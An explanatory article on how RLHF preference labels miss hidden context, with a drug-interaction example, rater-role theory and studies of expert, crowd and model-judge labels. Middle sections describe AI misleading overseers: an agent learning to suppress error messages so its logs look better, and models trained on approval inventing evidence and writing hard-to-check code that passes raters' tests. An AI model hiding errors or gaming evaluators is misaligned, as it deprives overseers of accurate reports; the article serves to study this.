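# RLHF and expert judgement: feedback on answers and feedback on reasoning

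## What a preference label records and how RLHF uses it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to text. The method is appealing because most people can say which of two answers they like better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question.

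A person's preference between two answers is useful only if they have the facts needed to judge which is better. Those facts are on the page for a poem or a thank-you letter, but often not for the kind of question people take to a doctor or a lawyer. Expert judgement is the choice a competent specialist would make in a particular case, given all the relevant facts. RLHF can train a model away from that judgement even when everyone involved is careful.

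Suppose someone on a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether to take ibuprofen for a headache, but doesn't mention the blood thinner. Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely, which is more dangerous for someone whose blood already clots slowly, so a pharmacist who knew about the blood thinner would recommend paracetamol (acetaminophen) instead. The reply "yes, ibuprofen is fine, take it with food" looks good to anyone who reads only the question. The blood thinner is hidden context, meaning a fact that affects which answer is best but that some person or model in the training process does not have.

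### From sampled answers to a trained model

The standard RLHF recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters, who compare or score a model's answers. It first trained the model to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of them submitted by users. The model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and raters ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair yields a preference label, a record that a rater preferred one answer to another for the same prompt.

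The labels go into a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. To connect these numbers to the raters' choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Fitting the reward model adjusts its scores to make the raters' actual labels as probable as possible.

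Last comes the policy, which is the model in training, viewed as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no new human labels at all. The danger is over-optimisation: training so hard on the reward model that its score rises while real quality stalls or falls. The reward model is accurate only for text like the text that raters compared, and a policy free to wander will find odd answers that score well for no good reason. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy then maximises

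average of r − β × average of log(new probability / old probability)

where β sets how strict the penalty is. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another can bring no gain. For that to hold, r − β × log(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every answer to the prompt, and rearranging gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use this result to develop DPO, which trains the policy directly on the labels without a separate reward model. DPO seeks the same optimum using the same labels, so it cannot recover anything the labels omit. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this reading, an answer the starting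 model would almost never give stays rare unless its reward is very large, and a rater's mistake counts as evidence just as a correct judgement does.

When the two formulas are combined, β controls how far a majority among raters becomes a certainty in the policy. Suppose seven in ten raters, none of whom knows about the blood thinner, prefer the ibuprofen answer to the paracetamol answer, and the starting model gives the two equal probability. The fitted scores then differ by log(7/3), about 0.85. The optimal policy chooses ibuprofen over paracetamol 70% of the time at β = 1, matching the raters, 84% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. Real training runs do not reach the optimum, so a real policy would fall somewhere short of these figures. The penalty is not much help here because it guards against a reward model that goes wrong on unfamiliar text, and "take ibuprofen with food"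 is very familiar text.

### What the label leaves out

A preference label records a prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected, but not the rater's reasons. One rater might choose an answer about paracetamol after thinking about drug interactions, and another might choose it because it was shorter, but their labels would be identical.

Raters often give more information than this, but the training discards it. Ouyang and colleagues had raters grade overall quality from 1 to 7 and tick boxes for problems such as invented facts or harmful advice, but the formula for fitting their reward model uses only which answer the rater preferred. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an eight-point scale in early work on Anthropic's Claude models that let raters record how strongly they preferred an answer. The developers still reduced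 it to a binary signal before fitting the reward model. A confident verdict from someone who knows the drug therefore counts the same as a near-guess from someone who doesn't.

The label is also purely relative. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives shown. If the model samples two answers that both recommend ibuprofen, one at a sensible dose and one at a high dose, the rater will rightly prefer the sensible dose, but the label won't record whether paracetamol would have been better. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. A reward model fitted to these labels therefore cannot record that every answer was bad.

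The label also omits the model's reasoning. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but a rater who compares only finished answers does not judge it. If one policy reached "paracetamol" by reasoning about common drug interactions and another produced it without that reasoning, both would get the same label. Training still strengthens whatever reasoning came before a rewarded answer, which can work well. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, which developed backtracking and self-reflection during reinforcement learning although nobody graded its steps. But R1 trained on problems whose answers a program could check. If raters lack the decisive fact and prefer ibuprofen, training would strengthen any reasoning that led to that answer.

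Ouyang and colleagues' raters did not write the users' prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. The researchers acknowledge that this guess could differ from what the user meant. Raters could skip a prompt if its task was very unclear, but they would not skip the ibuprofen question, because it looks clear.

Agreement between raters does not show that their choices are correct either. The raters who produced the training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of raters whose labels they had been trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other raters. The reward model was therefore about as good at predicting a rater's choices as another rater would be. These figures all measure how similar raters' choices are, and on the headache question raters might agree almost perfectly and all be wrong.

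### Answer, reasoning and result

People often confuse three kinds of feedback. Answer feedback is a judgement of the finished answer alone, as in ordinary RLHF. Reasoning feedback is a judgement of the steps that led to the answer, for instance a grade for each step. Result feedback is based on what happened after somebody acted on the answer.

These kinds of feedback can disagree about a single case. Say the person with the headache follows the chatbot's advice, takes ibuprofen, feels better and does not bleed. Feedback on the result would be favourable. An expert with the full facts would still call the answer wrong, because ibuprofen put the person at risk of bleeding and there was a safer painkiller in the cupboard. The reasoning is harder to grade. Recommending ibuprofen based on the question alone is defensible for most adults, but failing to consider what other medicines the person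 might be taking is less defensible.

The word "outcome" makes this worse because it means different things in machine learning and decision research. In machine learning, an "outcome reward" is a reward for the final answer, usually contrasted with "process" supervision of the reasoning. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* takes its title from that usage. In decision research, an outcome is what happened after the decision. A machine-learning engineer and a clinical researcher could agree to "reward good outcomes" and then build different systems, with the engineer scoring the recommendation and the researcher following up the patient.

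Raters who judge answers sometimes have to predict an answer's effects, even when no one tells them so. Early in the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions that raters could settle from the text, such as whether the answer contained violent content. The new labels were more reliable but measured less directly what the researchers had wanted to know.

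### Who lacks the missing fact

The reward model computes a score from only the prompt and the answer, but the expert's ranking also depends on the blood thinner. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces part of this mismatch to the method's origins. Reinforcement learning borrowed much of its mathematics from control theory, where a reward is a stable function of a fully described situation, such as the energy a machine uses. Human preferences shift over time and with the setting, but RLHF treats them as if they were rewards of this kind. Hidden context makes the problem particularly hard to fix, because even a perfectly consistent rater would label the same text differently after seeing the medication list.

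It matters a lot where in the process the fact is lost. Suppose the asker's medication list exists, perhaps in a pharmacy's records.

| What lacks the medication list | How this can happen | What it does to training |
|---|---|---|
| The rater | The chatbot can read the list, but the rater gets only the question and the answers. | Labels favour ibuprofen. The reward model reproduces the error, and the policy learns to disregard a fact it has. |
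| The reward model | The rater reads the list, but the stored label contains only the question and the answers. | Each label is right for its own asker, yet identical questions carry opposite labels. The reward model fits one compromise score. |
| The policy | The rater and the reward model have the list, but the chatbot gets only the question. | The scores are right, but the policy cannot tell one asker from another. It settles on whatever scores best on average, which may be a question about other medicines. |

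These gaps need different fixes, and fixing one can expose the next. A designer who shows raters the medication list but does not store it with the label has closed the gap in the top row and created the one in the middle row. A theorem on aggregation describes the compromise the reward model then reaches. In the simplest case, no list exists and the asker has told nobody about their medication. No comparison of the two recommendations can then reveal that this person needed paracetamol; only a later result, such as a bleed, would. The best any policy can do is ask, or give advice that is safe either way.

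### What raters are there to do

Who should have the medication list depends partly on the raters' role. In the philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) finds three conceptions of that role in the research literature, which usually leaves them unstated.

On the extension model, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and a designer who disagrees with a label may overrule it. On the evidence model, raters can tell the designers something they don't know, so the raters' disagreement gives the designers a reason to reconsider. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. On the authority model, raters have standing to decide because they represent the public, like a small legislature, and their decision counts even when there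 is no independent standard to check it against.

This choice determines much of the practical design. For extension, Coyne recommends that designers pick raters who tend to agree with them and test those raters against the designers' own labels. For evidence about facts, raters should be experts in the subject and be instructed to report what they know, and agreement between them is a reasonable check on quality. When raters supply evidence of community views or exercise authority, they should represent the population, and designers should record disagreement rather than discard dissenters as unreliable.

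Coyne classifies InstructGPT as an example of extension. Its designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when hiring raters they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Yet the instructions asked raters to ensure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying whose judgement of those qualities to use. Coyne suspects that such vagueness explains some of the low agreement between raters across the field, because raters may be answering different questions.

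Coyne places questions about medication under evidence about facts, because the designers know no more pharmacology than the raters do. That seems right for the ibuprofen case, but expertise alone does not make the evidence good. Coyne defends majority voting on factual questions with Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a group's majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Coyne also notes doubts about whether this always holds. The theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters err independently. Raters who all read the same question and all lack the same medication list meet neither assumption. A hundred such raters provide little more evidence than one, and the larger majority only makes the reward model more confident.

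Coyne's main recommendation is to split a judgement into parts and assign each part the role that suits it. In the headache answer, whether ibuprofen is safe for this person is a matter of evidence, while the designers decide how warm the tone should be. Reasonable people differ on whether a chatbot should recommend medicines at all, so either the designers or a representative public should decide that. A single label for "which answer is better?" combines all these judgements, and a rater put off by a curt paracetamol answer can unintentionally let tone override the pharmacological evidence. Coyne concedes that splitting requires more labels and more computation, and somebody still has to decide how much each part should weigh.

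### RLHF beside automatic checks and model judges in 2026

RLHF is now one source of reward among several. Where a program can check an answer, developers generally use the program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method as keeping the RLHF objective but replacing the reward model with a fixed test that gives a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. In *Lecture 5* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert notes that a program can confirm that the primes below 20 add up to 77, but not that an explanation of opportunity cost is clear. Lambert adds that this division is mostly a teaching device and that real training mixes the two kinds of reward. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models fitted to preferences work almost anywhere but are opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but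 need an answer that a machine can verify.

For open-ended questions, developers increasingly replace the rater with a language model, called a model judge, which often scores answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this extends training beyond subjects with checkable answers but makes it depend heavily on the judge's quality. The judge may still be trained on human preferences. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the open model of that name, describes a judge that learned from preference pairs and compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the conventional reward model with the model being trained, which judges its own answers guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations.

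The leading companies publish little about how much they still use human comparisons. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast from June 2026, Lambert guesses that some human preference data is still in use but that synthetic data plays a much bigger part, and says that reward models are no longer the main target of training. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that paid workers still help improve its models through "preference selection". A chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reasoning models as still using large amounts of RLHF in addition to their automatic checks.

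None of these arrangements suits the headache question well. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. The headache question has a right answer, but it depends on a fact the asker left out. A program could test for "paracetamol" only if someone who knew about the blood thinner had written the test. A model judge can probably draw on more pharmacology than most paid raters, and it might well account for the possibility of other medicines. But if it receives only the question and the answers, it lacks the same fact as the rater it replaced.

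## Showing raters the facts an answer depends on

The obvious remedy for a rater who lacks the medication list is to show it to them, but developers often don't, because records can be long or private and because much of what a current model does happens out of the rater's sight. A model may search the web, edit files and run commands for an hour before it answers, and the rater may see only the answer and a short log. Raters still have to choose, so they guess at what they can't see, and the model then learns from their guesses.

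### Rating what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a case where the policy observes everything that happens but the rater sees only a partial record. They assume that the rater values a record at the average value of the courses of events that could have produced it, weighted by the probability the rater gives each one. The rater's choices between two records then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages in place of the true values. Standard RLHF treats each choice as a judgement of what really happened, so the reward model learns how good things look to the rater. If the same events always leave the same record, and the rater supplies unlimited comparisons, the optimal policy under RLHF is the one that looks best to the rater on average.

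Two quantities measure how far looks and reality come apart. Overestimation error is the amount by which the rater's value for a course of events exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Underestimation error is the amount by which the rater's value falls short, or zero if it doesn't. Averaged over everything a policy does, they fit together like this:

value to the rater = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

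Lang and colleagues use the errors to define two ways a policy can fail compared with the truly best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error is lower and its true value is lower. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student spends the whole hour documenting last week's work, which leaves the adviser better informed but wastes the meeting because there is no time to plan the next steps.

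Their main theorem concerns cases where the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. In every such case, the policy that looks best shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above. The policy that looks best has a higher value to the rater than the truly best policy but a lower true value, so its overestimation error minus its underestimation error must be larger. That requires a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both. The result also covers DPO. "Deceptive" here means only that training favours behaviour that leaves raters with false beliefs, whether or not the model intends it.

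### A worked example: the hidden error message

In one of the paper's examples, an agent sets up software on a computer. It has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a setting that suppresses error messages. A hidden failure subtracts 6, because the user would rather know about it.

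The rater sees only the log. If only the drivers appear in it, the agent either stopped there, which is worth 1, or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, which is worth 1 − 6 = −5. A rater who assigns probability q to the hidden failure values such a log at 1 − 6q. The table shows the averages for two sets of numbers that Lang and colleagues also tested in simulation.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value, 50% chance of success | Value to a rater with q = 50% | True value, 10% chance of success | Value to a rater with q = 90% |
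|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA has an even chance of installing, the agent should try to install it without hiding any errors. RLHF instead teaches the agent to hide them, because this rater scores a bare log higher than a visible failure. The overestimation error is 1.5 points, so this is deceptive inflation. To prevent it, the rater would have to value a bare log below −4, the value of a visible failure. The rater would do so only if they thought the probability that a bare log hides a failure was above five in six.

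Suspicious raters can also train the agent to make the wrong choice. When CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop. But a rater who is 90% sure that a bare log conceals a failure marks stopping down heavily, so RLHF teaches the agent overjustification: it attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. No other level of suspicion would make the agent stop, because hiding errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping. Telling raters to be more sceptical therefore can't fix this case, but showing them the error messages would.

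In the headache example, the ibuprofen answer is deceptive inflation if only the chatbot can read the pharmacy's record. The rater may also undervalue the paracetamol answer, which can look overcautious to someone who doesn't know about the blood thinner. In that case, the ibuprofen answer also counts as overjustification, because it avoids that underestimation but is actually the worse answer. The definition is broader than the name suggests, since it covers this answer even though the answer doesn't justify anything.

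In their theorem, Lang and colleagues assume that the record depends only on what happened, so the policy can't make things up for the rater. This is a major limitation when applying the theorem to chatbots, which can make things up. A chatbot might write "because you take warfarin, choose paracetamol", which would give the rater the missing fact, but a rater who can't open the medication list can't tell whether the prescription is real.

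### What a model of the rater's beliefs can recover

Developers who can't show a rater the missing facts could still try to correct for the rater's guesses. If they know what the rater believes on seeing each log, they can look for true values that, averaged over those beliefs, would produce the rater's choices.

Lang and colleagues prove exactly how much this recovers. The rater's choices determine the true values except for a constant, which doesn't matter, and any change that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every record. Sometimes no such change exists and the method recovers everything, but in the CUDA example one does. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function could give success with errors suppressed a very high value, give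 ordinary success a low enough value to keep the average the same, and still match every choice. An agent trained on it would keep suppressing errors.

They tried the correction on four small simulated problems, with an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF found the truly best policy in none of the four, and the corrected version found it in three. The corrected version failed in the CUDA case with an even chance of success. It succeeded in the CUDA case with a 10% chance, but the theory had predicted the same ambiguity there, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. The other two successes came from a similar problem with a different software package, where the correction leaves no ambiguity.

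Somebody would have to work out what real raters believe about the facts they can't see, and those beliefs differ from person to person. Small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the recovered values, but this is guaranteed only where no ambiguity remains. A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average despite seeing little, but training keeps changing the policy, so raters' beliefs go out of date. Modelling beliefs looks like a fallback for facts that raters can't see, and a poor substitute for showing them the facts.

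### Scores with and without the asker's circumstances

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the missing facts change ratings of ordinary advice. The study collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money, such as how to lose weight without a gym. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary askers with low, medium or high vulnerability, covering 14 facts such as income, debt, health and family situation. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once given only the question and once given a profile as well.

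Without a profile, the average scores for the three models were between 4.6 and 5.1, where 5 means "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable asker, the same answers averaged between 2.8 and 3.2, where 3 means "somewhat unsafe". Low-vulnerability profiles raised the scores slightly, to between 5.1 and 5.8.

One profile describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer to the weight-loss question recommends weighing yourself once or twice a week and eating slightly less than you burn. This is reasonable advice for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse in this teenager. The answer suggests that anyone with a history of disordered eating check with a professional, but only at the very end. The other published case is less convincing. A delivery driver with an unstable income, no savings and $3,500 of expensive credit card debt asks what to do with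 a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object that the answer recommends putting the money in a savings account, where it would earn far less than the debt costs. But the answer recommends this only while the person decides, and its next step is to pay off high-interest debt.

The size of the drop is also hard to trust. The researchers acknowledge that nobody checked o3's scores against those of human experts. The instructions for scoring with a profile also included a line that highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than they would under the scoring rules alone, and that low-vulnerability users may score 1 point higher. Up to half of the two-point drop could come from that line. The direction is easier to believe, since the anorexia case is alarming even without a score.

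People do volunteer some facts when they ask for advice, so Kempermann and colleagues also added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question and collected new answers. They chose the facts either by what professionals considered most relevant or by what regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The choice made no significant difference, largely because the two lists were nearly the same. For highly vulnerable askers, scores given with the full profile rose from about 3 to almost 4. With five relevant facts in the question, the gap between scores given with and without the profile fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 on financial questions. On health questions it fell from 2.2 to 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 2.1 to 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the drop would have happened even if the answers hadn't improved, because the judge without a profile could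 now read the added facts in the question.

An earlier study, *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), included human raters. The researchers drew questions from five collections used to compare models, and kept 1,881 that three language models agreed were missing some context. They then had language models invent the context as follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might establish that the asker has high blood pressure. Human and model judges compared answers from pairs of models under three conditions: no context, context shown only to the judges, and context shown to both the judges and the answering models. Three people judged each of 100 questions per model pair and condition, and five model judges covered the full set.

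The models are old, but the pattern is still useful. Each cell gives the percentages of questions won by the first model and by the second, and the rest are ties.

| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40 – 49 | 41 – 51 | 53 – 33 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Models | 39 – 53 | 54 – 46 | 68 – 32 |
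| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59 – 38 | 46 – 36 | 56 – 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Models | 47.4 – 47.1 | 45 – 55 | 75 – 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39 – 54 | 37 – 50 | 49 – 34 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Models | 55 – 39 | 47 – 53 | 64 – 36 |

Giving the context only to the judges isolates its effect on their judgements, because the answers were the same as before. The added context reversed none of the human judges' winners but all three of the model judges', though one of those pairs had started almost level. The largest change among human judges was in the Claude and Llama pair, where Claude's lead fell from 21 points to 9 and ties rose from 4% to 18%. Each figure is based on at most 100 questions, so some of that change could be chance. Human judges did reverse two of the three rankings when the answering models also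 had the context, but they were reading different answers.

Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges react more strongly because they check systematically whether an answer satisfies each stated condition. This is also a reason for caution about the o3 figures, since a human rater given the same profiles might have changed their ratings less.

With context, judges also gave style, length and other surface features as reasons less often, by 5 to 7 percentage points, and relevance or correctness more often. Agreement between judges generally rose too, although only one of the increases was statistically significant for human judges. Higher agreement is a good sign because the judges had specific information on which to agree.

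### The dispute over models that learn to mislead raters

None of these comparisons involved training a model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment that did, but other researchers have since challenged an important part of it.

In the main task, a model based on Meta's open model Llama 2 answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained two versions, one with a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on such arguments and the other with a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In a separate task, a coding model earned a reward for each program that passed the problem's two easiest tests, which stood in for the simple tests human raters tend to write. Paid raters then judged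 the models' work from before and after training. They had three minutes for each passage question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

Training raised raters' approval of the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the version, but made the work barely more correct. The share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41% to 65% with the specialised reward model and from 47% to 70% with the general one. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and made arguments with fewer contradictions. Its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests raters wrote. Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach models to mislead people without any developer intending it.

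Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this work. When they reran the passage task with the general reward model, they reproduced the original pattern, with the reward rising and accuracy slipping slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They looked for the cause in the code and published what they found as ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

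During training, the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument without the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The policy received the story, but the code cut it to about 480 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the passages average about 5,000. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough to settle the question, and in 86–88% of cases it judged that the story did not. A policy given so little of the story can rarely work out the right answer, and a reward model without the story can't detect when it has.

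The researchers then fixed the set-up by giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switching to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and having the model argue before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Guessing would give 50%.

The original authors defended their decision not to show raters the whole story. The first author told the critics that human judges in earlier research on AI debate hadn't seen the whole story either. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll answer that those judges had other help in checking an argument. The original authors also argued that leaving out the story imitates real supervision, since a person short of time can't check every answer against a long document. They added that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that companies with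 less computing power than the leading laboratories may do the same. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

This defence has some merit, because raters and reward models often do lack the source document. But the paper presented its set-up as standard practice, and its main text never mentions that the reward model didn't have the story. An appendix table leaves the story out of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves it out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy received a shortened version. A reader could therefore hardly have worked out which model was given the story.

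As a check on their training, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model directly for correct answers. Its accuracy improved and it misled raters far less, which suggests that the training code worked. The check doesn't answer the objection about the reward model, because marking an answer against a key doesn't require reading the story.

The critics' case also has a gap. To find out which of their changes mattered, they ran an ablation, a test that undoes one change and keeps the others. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but took the story away from the reward model and shortened it for the policy again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the story clearly accounts for most of the improvement. But the original problem, reward rising while accuracy fell, did not return. In their article's summary, the critics attribute that problem entirely to the missing context, which the ablation doesn't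 support. The older model or the older prompts must have contributed, and the critics did not test those separately. They also limited the story for the policy and the reward model at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much harm comes from withholding it from the reward model alone.

Several other parts of the original study remain untested. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll did not repeat the human ratings, retrain with the specialised reward model or retrain the coding model, citing a tight computing budget. They found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and think such misleading has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

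The passage experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that training doesn't teach a model to answer a question correctly when neither the policy nor the reward model has the text that settles the question. The programming result has not been refuted so far and deserves more weight, though nobody has repeated it with the complete problems.

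### Deciding what goes on the rater's screen

A designer can start by showing raters the information the policy had. In the analysis by Lang and colleagues, misleading behaviour is rewarded because the policy has information the rater lacks. The developer's own system already holds that information. For the headache question, it is the medication list, if the chatbot could read it. For an agent, it is the commands the agent ran and everything they returned. This record has to come from software the agent can't alter, or the agent could hide its own errors.

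Facts that the policy lacks need different treatment. A rater who knows about the anorexia will mark down the weight-loss answer, but the model that wrote it could not have known. Profiles like those of Kempermann and colleagues are useful for testing, where the aim is to find out whom an answer could hurt. In training, a designer should either give the policy the same facts or keep them from the rater and ask the rater to judge the answer for everyone who might plausibly have sent the question. A rater on the headache question would then have to remember that some of those people take blood thinners. An answer that asks about other medicines should do well by that standard, although raters have other reasons to dislike clarifying questions.

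Specialists can say which facts they would want, but they don't always agree. Kempermann and colleagues asked ten professionals per topic to rank the 14 facts by relevance, and measured their agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.84 for managing debt, where income, debts and savings ranked highest, and 0.15 for drinking and other risky habits. A fixed form would probably serve raters well for debt, but for drinking they may need the whole case history or the freedom to ask for more.

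A small trial can settle many of these choices. One group of raters labels a few hundred pairs of answers without a given fact, a comparable group labels the same pairs with it, and the researchers count how many preferences change. Two groups will disagree on some pairs even when they see the same thing, so the count should be compared with that baseline. A fact that changes few preferences beyond the baseline can usually be left out, unless those few are dangerous to get wrong. The trial should use the people or the model judge that will produce the real labels, since Malaviya and colleagues found that people and model judges can respond very differently to the same context.

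Showing raters a document doesn't mean they will read it. In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters had three minutes for a passage that would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Even before the policy was trained with RLHF, they misjudged more than 40% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Raters need either more time or a shorter extract. The policy shouldn't choose the extract, because the trained model in that study supported wrong answers with carefully picked quotations. In the repaired experiment by Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, the judge was told which quotations matched the story word for word, a check that catches invented quotations but not misleading selections of real ones.

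Raters should also be able to record that they can't judge an answer. Wen and colleagues gave their raters an "unsure" option but set the bonuses for the programming task to discourage its use, so raters had a financial reason to guess. A designer who collects "unsure" responses learns which questions need more context and can leave those questions out of the training data until raters have it.

Privacy or cost will keep some facts from raters. A designer can pay for a small number of labels from people who see all the facts, perhaps pharmacists with permission to read the records, and compare them with the cheaper labels for the same pairs. If the two sets disagree mainly on questions about medicines, those questions should get fully informed labels first.

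## Choosing who rates: lay people, experts or model judges

A rater who can see the medication list still has to know what it means. A pharmacist who sees warfarin on the list will reject the ibuprofen answer, while someone who doesn't know that warfarin is a blood thinner may still prefer it. Experts usually cost more than lay raters, so a designer needs to know how much the labels depend on who produces them.

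### Expert and crowd labels for the same answers

The most direct evidence comes from MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two experts and two ordinary online workers (the "crowd") labelled every comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant subject, a looser standard than requiring a practising pharmacist.

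Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared labels from experts and crowd workers. Two raters from each group judged each comparison, choosing either answer or a tie. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. Because a split between two raters leaves no majority, Jha's main analysis uses only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The expert and crowd labels differed on 23.6% of these comparisons. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie.

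Some of this difference may have nothing to do with expertise. Two pairs of experts would also disagree sometimes, and MultiPref has too few experts per comparison to show how often. Jha's other data set, the older benchmark MT-Bench, gives some indication. MT-Bench's authors and a group of recruited experts rated some of the same answers. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Both groups were well qualified, yet they chose opposite winners about as often as the experts and the crowd did in MultiPref.

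Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum, because the comparisons raters agree on tend to be the easy ones. But the figure for the whole collection ranges from 2.5% if every split pair counts as a tie to 29.8% if splits are resolved in favour of answer A.

### Why a ranking can survive when the labels change

Jha also ranked the six models once with expert labels and once with crowd labels, and the rankings were identical. A model's rank depends on its win rate over many comparisons, so disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose experts prefer a model's answer in 550 of 1,000 comparisons, and the crowd turns 50 of those wins into losses and 42 losses into wins. The two groups disagree on 92 comparisons, but the model's win rate moves only from 55% to 54.2%.

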